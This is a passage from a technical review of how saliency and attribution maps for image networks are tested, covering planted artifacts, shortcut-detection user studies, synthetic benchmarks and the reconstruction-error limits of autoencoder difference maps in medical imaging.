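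Their explanation may be correct, but the random order probably had an unfair advantage on deletion as well. Removing random pixels adds something like noise, and the same study found that noise reduced this network's accuracy much more than blur did. Accuracy fell to 67% at the third of five noise levels and to 20% at the fifth, but stayed above 90% up to the fourth level of blur. This tolerance to blur could also explain the insertion scores. With a single fill, a random order should give about the same area for deletion and insertion, as it did for VMamba (5.47 and 5.48 for the two orders of removal). Here the areas are 0.225 and 0.902, so the two curves almost certainly used different fills, with blur for insertion. If the network can recognise many diseases in the blurred picture before any pixels return, every order will score highly and the test will barely distinguish good maps from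 bad ones.

A fairer control would remove random blobs of the same size and shape as the highlighted regions, so that both sets of images are damaged in the same way. Neither study reports one. The hand-sign maps outperformed the control despite its noise-like damage, which makes that result more convincing. For the plants, the removal tests don't show whether Grad-CAM found the pixels that the network relied on.

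Sakib and colleagues kept deletion as their main score, while Mandal and colleagues preferred insertion. Each group favored the score on which its own maps did better, and gave sensible reasons for the choice, but only after seeing the results. Kakati and Puhan avoided this problem by naming the main fill and the equivalence margin before they ran the final comparison. As a result, they had to report that their method's lead disappeared when the fill changed.

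## Artifacts and rules planted in the training data

Removal tests alter images after training, so the network may just be reacting to the damage. Researchers can avoid this by adding a mark, such as a watermark, to the images of one class before training the network on them. The mark is then a normal part of the network's training data, and the researchers know where it is before they compute any map.

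Researchers who plant a mark in the training data still have to show that the network relies on it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from the X-rays of a general hospital and a cancer centre. Only the cancer centre stamps the time in the corner, and its patients have cancer more often, so the timestamp predicts the label and the network may use it. But the network could also judge the X-ray as a doctor would. A map that left the timestamp blank would then be correct, and a test that treated the timestamp as the right answer would wrongly reject the map.

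### Labels that force the network to use the artifact

Zhou and colleagues solve this by making the rest of the picture useless for predicting the label. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the labels are random. They then add an artifact to every image whose new label is positive. If a network gets 95% of 200 test images right, it must be using the artifact, because the probability of getting that many right by guessing is below $10^{-40}$.

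The researchers collected photographs of birds from Flickr, 1,200 per species, and paired species that networks often confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They then trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, each with one of five artifacts planted in its training data: a blur around the edge of the picture, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, a vertical stripe with random pixels, or a watermark that read "IMG" and four digits. They computed attribution maps for the roughly 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate.

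Their score, the attribution percentage, is the share of a map's total score that falls inside a region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |R_i|}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

Here $F$ is the area where the artifact can appear, even on images without it, because a network can use the watermark's absence to classify an image as negative. A random map would have an attribution percentage equal to the region's share of the image. Zhou and colleagues expect a correct map to have one near 100%, whatever the region's size.

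None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its score inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside scored about 3.3 times as much as one outside. This is clearly better than random, but almost a third of the score still fell on the rest of the image, which by itself contained no information about the label.

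The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks try to detect the watermark and output "negative" by default if they don't find one. LIME is also limited because it can cover a watermark but cannot easily create one. A map may therefore mislead people about why a network gave a negative output, such as "no cancer".

In further experiments, the researchers varied how much the networks relied on the artifact and how visible it was. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the artifact, so the attribution percentage should rise too. The percentage rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also detected watermarks more easily in larger type than in smaller type, although people need help most with artifacts that are hard to see.

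They also raised $r$ above 0.5, so that the birds again partly predicted the label, and used the Shapley value to calculate how to divide the credit. Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and the network is always right. The accuracy is 50% without any information, at most 80% with the bird alone, and 100% with the artifact, with or without the bird. Adding the artifact gains 50 points without the bird and 20 with it, for an average of 35. Adding the bird gains 30 points without the artifact and none with it, for an average of 15. The artifact should therefore get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution percentages for watermarks fell as expected when $r$ increased, but those for the other artifacts didn't. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because SHAP divides a single output among pixels, while this calculation divides the accuracy over a whole dataset.

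The attribution percentage can be low even when a map clearly highlights an artifact, because faint scores elsewhere add up over many pixels. Suppose an artifact covers 5% of an image and each of its pixels scores ten times as much as any other pixel. Anyone looking at the map would notice the artifact, but its attribution percentage is only 34%. Squaring all the scores would raise this to 84% without changing the ranking of the pixels.

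For some of the artifacts, 100% may also be the wrong target. A good network might detect a darkened centre by comparing its brightness with that of the rest of the photograph, using the surroundings as a suppressor variable. A faithful map would then mark both the centre and the surroundings. This objection applies less to the watermark, because a network can recognise the letters without using the bird.

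### Birds against the sky

An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), pasted every bird onto a picture of the sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs without scrambling the labels. The network also classified backgrounds that contained no animal with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to rely on the background. The study then compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with a map that marked only the background.

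For 13 of the methods, the structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70. For the other two, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, it was below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues also used a more lenient target, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the same background without the animal. Against this target, all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad scored highest. The lenient target mainly tests whether a method treats a background the same way with and without an animal in front of it, so an edge detector would probably do well too.

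Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate when it saw only the animals. The 97% shows that the background was enough to classify the pictures, but not that the network ignored the animals, so a map that marked a dog may have been correct. Even when the dog is cut out, the shape of the hole in the bamboo reveals that the picture shows a dog. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) used a network with a planted shortcut of this kind to check its own faithfulness tests. The shortcut check and the tests both ranked SG-IG-SQ, a variant of integrated gradients, above the original method, but their agreement means little if the shortcut check is wrong about which pixels the network used.

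Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and one type of attribution map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients maps, it was 3 for both. Most participants who saw the faulty model said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the model.

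They rejected other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. When the training data contained wrong labels, for example, the median ratings were 1, 2 and 1. The maps would have been little help in detecting those labels. In a separate comparison, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in the bird and dog data, and the map of a mislabelled image had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 with its map from a network trained on the correct label. This similarity doesn't necessarily count against the maps, because a network that never learned the wrong label may have treated the image in the same way as the network trained on the correct one.

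### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

The researchers in these tests knew what to look for, but an engineer inspecting a new model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore asked whether a map could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background in one class of images, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

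They tested whether each network relied on an artifact by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the artifact, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every artifact and class. This test measures reliance directly and doesn't require changing the labels. It shows that the artifact can determine the answer, although the network may also use other features.

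The table gives the average SSIM for the hand X-rays with the tag, where the networks had to estimate the child's stage of development.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
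| Faulty and sound networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and sound networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty network's maps resembled the tag, so an engineer looking at tagged images could have noticed the problem. But the sound network's maps resembled the tag almost as much, and for the dog photographs its gradient maps were even closer to the tag (0.76 against 0.71). An engineer who saw a bright tag could easily have rejected the sound network. The methods were even less reliable for the blurred background, which has no clear outline.

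An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. The last row of the table supports this for guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly differed between the two networks. For the other methods, the maps did differ: the SSIM was below 0.4, which the researchers describe as weak similarity. A comparison between two sound networks from separate training runs is missing. If their maps differed just as much, the difference would not be a warning sign.

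The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some learned in advance which shortcuts the model might use. Participants rated sound and faulty dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, each using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV, a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or the predictions alone. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.

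| Median rating of the faulty model | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Participants who used SmoothGrad became more cautious about the faulty model but didn't reject it, even when they knew what kind of fault to look for. They rejected it only if they knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV, which tests for a named concept directly.

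### What a trained detector finds in the maps

People may miss the signs of a shortcut even if the map contains them. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell from one map whether it came from a faulty network. For each artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple pictures of shapes, with different starting weights. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the rest. This supplies the comparison missing before, because the classifier has to ignore the ordinary differences between training runs.

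It was right for 80% of the maps when the artifact was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures without the artifact from the class that normally had it, the accuracies were 84%, 90% and 86%, so the maps often contained traces of a shortcut that wasn't in the picture. For pictures of other classes without the artifact, the accuracy was only 59% to 69%.

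The study's title refers to unknown shortcuts, but the classifier had seen maps from 70 networks with the same shortcut. An engineer who suspects a single model has no such collection. The results show that the maps contain information about the shortcut, but using that information may require examples of the fault the engineer is looking for.

Cardozo and colleagues also found that SSIM can barely distinguish a perfect map from noise. They made artificial maps that marked a planted stripe perfectly, and others that were only noise. The SSIM with the correct answer was 1.000 for the perfect maps and 0.965 for the noise. Their classifier separated the two easily, with 82% accuracy on the perfect maps and 51% on the noise. In contrast, Adebayo and colleagues reported an SSIM near zero for two random pictures. The constant in the SSIM formula may explain the difference, since it pushes the result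 towards 1 when the scores in both maps vary little. An SSIM of 0.65 is therefore hard to interpret without the SSIM of a useless map processed in the same way.

### Simple shapes and written rules

The artifacts so far were single features that a network could use alone. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF for networks that combine several features. Its images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The researchers label the images by a chosen rule and train a network on them. They then check its accuracy separately for every combination of objects, which shows whether it has learned the rule or only something that usually gives the same labels. Accuracy was at least 90% for every combination and usually close to 100%.

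Two of the rules were simple, such as "positive if there is a large box", and five were complex. In one complex rule, the answer depends on the letter if there is no large box. If there is a large box, the letter doesn't matter, and the answer is positive only if there is also a small box. A map succeeded if more than half of its score was on the relevant objects.

With the simple rules, integrated gradients, LRP and several other methods succeeded on average, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. All the methods did worse when the picture contained more objects, even under the same rule. With the complex rules, the best methods only just reached one half on average. Only one method, a variant of LRP, succeeded on every combination of objects, and it did so for only one rule. The integrated gradients maps marked nearly every object in the picture under all seven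 rules, so no one could tell from them which rule a network followed. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far below one half on its worst combination, even for the simple rules.

Knowing the rule doesn't always settle which pixels a map should mark. Under the complex rule above, a picture with a large box and the letter A gets a negative answer because the small box is missing. The benchmark requires the score to be on the large box, but without that box the answer would depend on the letter A and would still be negative. The large box would therefore appear irrelevant in a removal test. The missing small box does matter, but it could have been almost anywhere, so a faithful map might reasonably spread some of its score over the black background. This ambiguity weakens the results for the complex rules, but not for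 the rule about the large box alone when that box is in the picture. The gradient and SmoothGrad had trouble even with the simple rules.

### Questions about coloured objects

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses questions to change which object in an image matters. Its 10,000 computer-generated images each show 3 to 10 geometric objects on a grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the map should highlight the sphere, and for a question about another object in the same image, it should highlight that object instead. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones. The network tested answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

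For those questions, LRP put an average of 85% of its score on the right object, compared with 71% for integrated gradients, 60% for SmoothGrad, 58% for guided backpropagation and 49% for the gradient. Arras and colleagues also reported that Grad-CAM did very poorly. These percentages are not comparable with those for the bird photographs. The researchers tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels and kept the one that gave each method its best result. For this measure, the best combinations squared the scores, which reduces the weight of faint speckle.

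Each method's settings were also chosen on the benchmark itself. Integrated gradients scored 27% with a black baseline and 71% with the average colour of the training images as the baseline. Someone with an ordinary network has no known correct attributions to use in choosing a baseline, so 71% is an optimistic estimate of how well the method would do there.

The best version of LRP applied essentially the $z^+$ rule in nearly every layer, although Sixt and colleagues had shown that this rule loses information from the later layers. The two results are probably compatible. The question changes this network's activations, and LRP divides credit according to those activations, so the map can follow the question even if it is insensitive to which output is being explained. A method can therefore pass this test and still give nearly the same map for two classes in an ordinary photograph.

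The benchmark assumes that the network relies on the object in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which require looking at the object, and the results for the three best methods improved by at most 0.02. This makes the assumption plausible, but they did not remove the other objects to see whether the answers changed. In a crowded picture, the network may also use the other objects by ruling them out.

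### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, solved the fill-value problem by including birds with missing parts in the training data. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. In half of the 50,000 training images, they left out a random number of parts and trained the network to accept every species that matched the remaining ones. They can remove a beak from any of the 500 test images by redrawing the bird without it.

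They then removed each part in turn, recorded how much the score for the species fell, ranked the parts by that drop, and compared the ranking with the map's. The study reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table converts them to ordinary rank correlations.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
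| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The best method differed for each network, and no method did well on ResNet-50. The maps tracked a change of class much better. When the researchers computed maps for two other species that each shared two parts with the bird, integrated gradients gave more weight to the right parts in 91% to 98% of comparisons. Taking absolute values reduced this to between 74% and 86%, which is further evidence that software should not discard the signs.

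Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods are bad at ranking parts, or that a single map is too simple a description of the network. The design of the birds may also be responsible. There are 2,592 possible combinations of parts and only 50 species, so a bird that has lost one part usually still matches only one species. The network therefore learns to give the same answer when a part is missing. The test ranks five changes in the network's output that may all be small, so a correct map could do badly. The results for different classes don't have this weakness, because they depend on which parts belong to which species.

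### Parts of the picture that cannot matter

Grid tests join several pictures into one and check whether the attribution map for a class marks the tile showing that class. Hesse and colleagues object that such a grid can be unlike the images the network was trained on. An ordinary network may also use the neighbouring tiles, in which case marking them would be correct.

A stricter version connects each output to only one tile. The other tiles cannot affect that output, whatever the network has learned, so any nonzero score on them is an error. The gradient always passes this test because the derivative for an unconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM can fail because it also applies its averaged weights to unconnected tiles. The test can't show whether a map marks the right pixels within the connected tile.

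### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features are usually compact and have sharp borders, which makes them easy to score. But even a patch like this doesn't determine exactly where a map should be bright. A network may recognise a white square by its corners, and its filters cover pixels on both sides of the border. A map that marked a thin outline around the square could be faithful and still lose points for every marked pixel outside the square. Hesse and colleagues allow for this by slightly enlarging the outline of each part before they add up the scores.

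Many natural features have no border. A network that diagnoses a disease from the texture of a whole lung, or recognises a photograph by its lighting, uses something closer to the blurred background than to the hospital tag, and the maps handled the blur worst of all the artifacts. Natural features are also numerous and overlap, while the bird networks with scrambled labels had only one thing to learn. A method's success with a watermark is therefore weak evidence that it can describe how an ordinary network recognises a horse.

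Failure on these tests is more likely than success to carry over to real images. Kim and colleagues regard the results on their simple images as a rough upper limit for what the methods can do in practice. The drop in performance on stadium backgrounds supports this, although those backgrounds are only one step towards real photographs. A method that fails with rules about boxes might conceivably do better with features that networks learn naturally. Still, it would be odd to trust a method to reveal an unknown shortcut if it misses a known one of the same kind.

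Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method with planted artifacts before using it on a real model. Developers should train a similar model that is certain to use a known feature, and check that the method finds it. A hospital worried about tags on its X-rays could plant a tag, scramble the labels, train a model on these images and compute the maps. If the maps do not mark the planted tag, a blank corner on the real model's maps is not good evidence that the real model does not rely on tags. The hospital should also run the check on a model that does not rely on the tag, because with the hand X-rays the maps marked the tag even when the network did not rely on it.

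## Difference maps and the residual left by an imperfect decoder

Planting a tag in the training data can test a map that explains a classifier, but most difference maps don't involve a classifier. They mark whatever differs between an image and a healthy-looking version of it made by a decoder, so the decoder's mistakes on healthy tissue show up in the same colours as a tumour would.

### Three ways to make the comparison image

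The simplest method passes a scan once through an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$ trained together on healthy images. The encoder turns the scan $x$ into a latent code $z = E(x)$, a short list of numbers, and the decoder produces the reconstruction $\hat x = D(z)$. Training usually reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. Many studies use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds random noise to the codes during training and penalises their distribution for differing from a standard normal.

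Restoration replaces the single pass with a search. Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, trained a decoder on a million small patches from retinal scans without visible fluid. It learned to turn random codes into realistic patches by competing with a second network, the discriminator, which tried to tell generated patches from real ones. This kind of training provides no encoder, so the software has to find the right code for a new patch by trial. It starts from a random code, draws the patch and repeatedly adjusts the code by gradient descent to reduce

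$$\mathcal{L}(z) = (1-\lambda)\sum |x - D(z)| + \lambda \sum |\phi(x) - \phi(D(z))|$$

where $\phi$ stands for the features that the discriminator computes inside one of its layers. The first term keeps the generated patch close to the new one, and the second keeps it close to what the networks learned about normal tissue. The weights of both networks stay fixed. After the last step, $|x - D(z)|$ is the difference map. Another version adjusts the pixels of the image itself until a VAE rates it as sufficiently normal. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* (2020) used 500 steps of this kind per slice, which took several seconds, or several minutes for a whole brain.

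Counterfactual editing does start from a classifier $f$, and looks for a similar image that the classifier would answer differently. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any image that changes the classification counts as a counterfactual explanation, but a good one is close to the original. Following the classifier's gradient pixel by pixel seldom gives a useful picture. As Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, explain, it tends to produce adversarial examples, in which an invisible change has a large effect on the answer. Many methods therefore edit the latent code and let a decoder draw the result. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, did this for chest X-rays with a single gradient:

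$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

A negative $\lambda$ lowers the classifier's output. If the classifier predicts an enlarged heart, the heart should shrink as $\lambda$ becomes more negative. Some methods continue until the class changes, while Cohen and colleagues stop when the prediction has dropped by 30%. *LeapFactual* (2025) reports that in older methods the gradient may vanish, stopping the edit before the image reaches the target class.

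### Anomaly minus error

Let $h$ be the scan as it would have looked without the disease, and let $a$ be the change that the disease made, so that the input is $x = h + a$. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, describe abnormal scans in this way. Outside the abnormal region, $a$ is zero. An ideal decoder would return exactly $h$, and the difference map would be $a$. A real decoder returns $\hat x = h + e$, where $e$ is its error, so the map is

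$$x_i - \hat x_i = \begin{cases} a_i - e_i & \text{inside the abnormal region} \\ -e_i & \text{everywhere else} \end{cases}$$

The error $e$ is the source of the reconstruction noise. It covers the healthy part of the map and also distorts the part that matters. If the software ranks pixels by the size of the difference, a healthy pixel $j$ outranks an abnormal pixel $i$ when

$$|e_j| > |a_i - e_i|$$

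*On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* (Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition of this kind. When the condition holds, changing the threshold can't help, because any threshold low enough to mark pixel $i$ also marks pixel $j$.

A row of six pixels is enough to show the problem. The healthy row is dark on the left and bright on the right, and the disease dims the last pixel by 0.2. The decoder removes the anomaly completely, but blurs the healthy row by replacing each pixel with a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour. (At the ends, the missing neighbour has the same value as the last pixel.)

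| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reconstruction | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.2 |

The abnormal pixel ranks third, behind the two healthy pixels at the edge, so the average precision is one third. The best possible Dice score is 0.5, which requires marking all three pixels.

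If the decoder also copies half of the anomaly, it reconstructs the last pixel as 0.9 and the signal falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In general, copying a share $c$ of the anomaly leaves a signal of $(1-c)a$. The pixel still ranks third in this short row, but in a real scan it would also rank below every healthy pixel with a residual between 0.1 and 0.2.

The position of the anomaly also matters. Suppose the disease dims the fourth pixel, instead of the sixth, by 0.2. The input there is 0.8 and the reconstruction is 0.75, so the difference is only 0.05. The blur and the disease both darken this pixel, so their effects nearly cancel in the difference map. If the disease had brightened the pixel by 0.2, the difference would be 0.45 and the pixel would rank first. The brightness of a spot in a difference map is therefore a poor guide to how abnormal the tissue is.

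Both $e$ and $h$ are hard to determine for real scans. The error depends on the anomaly because the encoder compresses the whole image at once, so a lesion can change how the decoder draws tissue elsewhere. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (Senellart, Solal and colleagues, 2026) simulated the reduced brain metabolism of Alzheimer's disease in scans of healthy people, so the healthy version of each scan was known. Adding the anomaly raised the baseline model's squared error against the healthy version by about 42%. Part of this increase is anomaly copied into the reconstruction, but the 42% figure doesn't show how much.

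For a real patient, nobody has a healthy version of the scan. *VariaFlow* (2026) calls healthy reconstruction an ill-posed inverse problem, meaning that the scan does not determine a single answer. A decoder could draw a plausible healthy brain whose folds differ from the patient's, and the map would mark all the differences.

### Why edges and texture have the largest errors

For the blur in the example, the error at each pixel is a quarter of the second difference of the healthy row:

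$$e_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(h_{i-1} - 2h_i + h_{i+1})$$

The error is zero where the brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate, and large where it changes abruptly. Fine texture produces larger errors than a single edge. Blurring the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 turns every pixel except the two at the ends into 0.5, so each is off by 0.5, twice the error at the edge.

Training a decoder on squared error blurs uncertain edges, much as averaging neighbouring pixels would. Suppose the latent code records that there is a boundary but not where it is, so that a certain pixel is dark (0) in half of the healthy images with this code and bright (1) in the other half. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is 0.5. The decoder therefore produces a gradual transition wherever it lacks the information to place an edge. The folds of the brain differ a great deal between healthy people, so a short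 code is likely to leave out much of their detail. *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images* trimmed the rim of the brain from every map because of the prominent residuals there and along the folds.

A low average error can hide this problem, because edges and fine details make up a small part of most images. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) shows an example in which a plain autoencoder reproduced a photograph with very low squared error but lumped together the ropes on a cow's head. The VAE in the same comparison blurred the whole picture.

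Sharper edges do not necessarily reduce the error. If a decoder draws the healthy row as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the edge is perfectly sharp but one pixel out of place, and the error at that pixel is 1 instead of 0.25. One model in the brain study behaved much like this. Its reconstructions were the crispest of all, but they often showed different anatomy from the input.

Blurring removes the detail that a decoder reproduces least accurately, so a damaged image can have a smaller residual than a good one. Blurring the example row a second time changes no pixel by more than 0.0625. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) observed the same effect with a VAE that was trained on sharp photographs and was supposed to flag blurred ones. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the input, was 27.59 decibels for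 sharp photographs and 37.01 for the most blurred. This corresponds to a squared error almost nine times smaller for the most blurred photographs.

### The capacity trade-off

A better decoder, for instance one with a longer latent code, would reduce reconstruction noise, but if it can reproduce any healthy detail, it may also be able to reproduce a tumour. In the extreme case, the network returns every input unchanged, so $e = a$ and the map is blank for every patient, including those with tumours. Nothing in the training rules this out, because such a network would reconstruct healthy images perfectly.

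According to Cai and colleagues, the latent code should ideally contain everything needed to draw the healthy image and nothing about the lesion, so its entropy, or information content, should equal that of healthy images. They tested this by varying the length of the code from 128 numbers down to one. In one collection of chest X-rays, the probability that an abnormal image scored higher than a normal one was 60.5% with 128 numbers, 72.9% with four and 66.5% with one. For a collection of brain tumours, the best length was 32, and a code of one number did worse than guessing. In both collections, shortening the code first improved performance and then reduced it, as the theory predicts.

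Their results for single pixels fit the theory less well. On another set of brain tumours, the average precision of the maps was 25.6% when the decoder received 128 numbers, 36.1% with eight and 35.9% with one. A decoder given only one number can hardly reproduce a particular person's brain, so it probably produces something close to an average brain. Comparing every patient with an average brain apparently located tumours about as well as the best autoencoder did. But the results varied a lot between training runs, so small differences mean little.

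The theory also gives no way to find the right length without using data from sick patients. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) points out that researchers still choose it from their test results, and that Cai and colleagues had no way to measure the entropy they wanted to match. *MLE-UVAD* (2026) has since added a low-entropy term to the training objective for video, but users still have to choose the weight of that term.

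Of the seven versions in Senellart and colleagues' final comparison, the one with the lowest reconstruction error on healthy scans had the lowest average precision on the simulated disease, 48%, compared with 56% for the best. Choosing the model with the lowest error, the most obvious method when only healthy images are available, would therefore have been a mistake. The gap in precision may matter less for diagnosis than for maps, since all the versions separated 50 real Alzheimer's patients from 50 healthy people about equally well.

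Even an autoencoder with a very short code can reproduce an abnormal image perfectly, leaving nothing in the difference map. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, start with a linear autoencoder, which finds the flat surface that best fits the normal data and moves every input to the nearest point on it. Suppose that normal images have two pixels of equal brightness, between 0 and 1. The surface is then the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The abnormal image (0.2, 0.8) moves to (0.5, 0.5) and leaves a clear difference. But the image (50, 50), far outside the normal range, is already on the line, so the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly. Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder with a code shorter than its input perfectly reproduces some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

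Networks with ReLUs can behave in the same way, because far from the training data no more units switch on or off and the network becomes linear. Bouman and Heskes also trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s with a code of just two numbers. By searching the latent space for such failures, they found an image that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether these blind spots appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. The experiment shows that a short code and good performance on healthy images can't rule out a lesion falling into a blind spot, though it doesn't show that ordinary lesions often do.

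Yamaç and colleagues describe both failures in the same geometric terms. Suppose every healthy brain has an extra fold on either the left or the right. Each brain can then be described by three numbers: the anatomy that everyone shares, the left fold and the right fold. Healthy brains look like $(s, t, 0)$ or $(s, 0, t)$. A linear decoder that can draw both variants can also draw any mixture of them, including $(s, t, t)$, a brain with both folds. If this combination is a sign of disease, the map will be blank, a failure Yamaç and colleagues call join blindness. A decoder with too little capacity may keep only the shared anatomy and draw $(s, 0, 0)$ for everyone, so the map marks a normal fold in every healthy person. They call this meet preference.

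They prove that the best decoder among those that can draw every normal image is one that can draw nothing else, because any other image it could draw might be closer to some anomaly. Such a decoder generally has to be nonlinear, and training it only to reproduce healthy images does not penalize it for being able to draw others. The proof assumes that the decoder always returns the nearest image it can draw, which real networks do only approximately.

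Even this ideal decoder would not give a clear map in the example. The brain with both folds is equally close to the two healthy variants, so the decoder could remove either fold. The map would mark whichever fold the decoder removed, and that location would be arbitrary even though the diagnosis would be correct.

Newer decoders face the same trade-off. A diffusion model adds noise to a scan and then removes it, replacing what was lost with healthy-looking tissue. *CADD* (2025) notes that enough noise to erase a lesion may also erase distinctive features of the patient's healthy tissue. Because of this trade-off, a lower error on healthy scans is not in itself evidence of a better map. Images with known anomalies are needed to find out whether a decoder more often leaves lesions in place or erases healthy detail.

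### What a difference map explains

Even a perfect difference map would show only how an image differs from what the decoder learned as normal from its training images. If those images were all of young adults, for instance, the map might mark the ordinary shrinkage of an old person's brain as abnormal. According to the review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), detection can get significantly worse when as few as 3% of the training scans are of diseased brains.

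Replacing all the weights of a separate classifier with random numbers would not change such a map, so it would fail the randomisation test as an explanation of the classifier. It could still be excellent at showing what is unusual.

Pohland and Tomlin (2024) illustrate the distinction in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*. They wanted to explain a score that estimates how likely an image classifier is to be right. One of their methods hid a region of the image, had an autoencoder fill it in, and measured the error. Another used the gradient of the score. They trained the models on pictures of an empty lunar landscape and tested them on pictures with astronauts and buildings. The reconstruction error identified unfamiliar pixels with 96.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the gradient. But as Pohland and Tomlin acknowledge, the reconstruction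 method doesn't depend on the score at all, and the gradient shows more directly which pixels the score depends on. Their accuracy figures measure how well a map finds unfamiliar objects, so they don't establish which method explains the score better.

A difference map also may not fully explain the anomaly detector it belongs to. The detector of Schlegl and colleagues includes a term for the discriminator's features in its score, but the difference map does not show this term. In *Context-encoding Variational Autoencoder for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Zimmerer, Kohl and colleagues (2018) point out that an anomaly can push the latent code outside its normal range even if the decoder reproduces the image perfectly. A detector that checks the code could then flag the image even though the difference map is blank.

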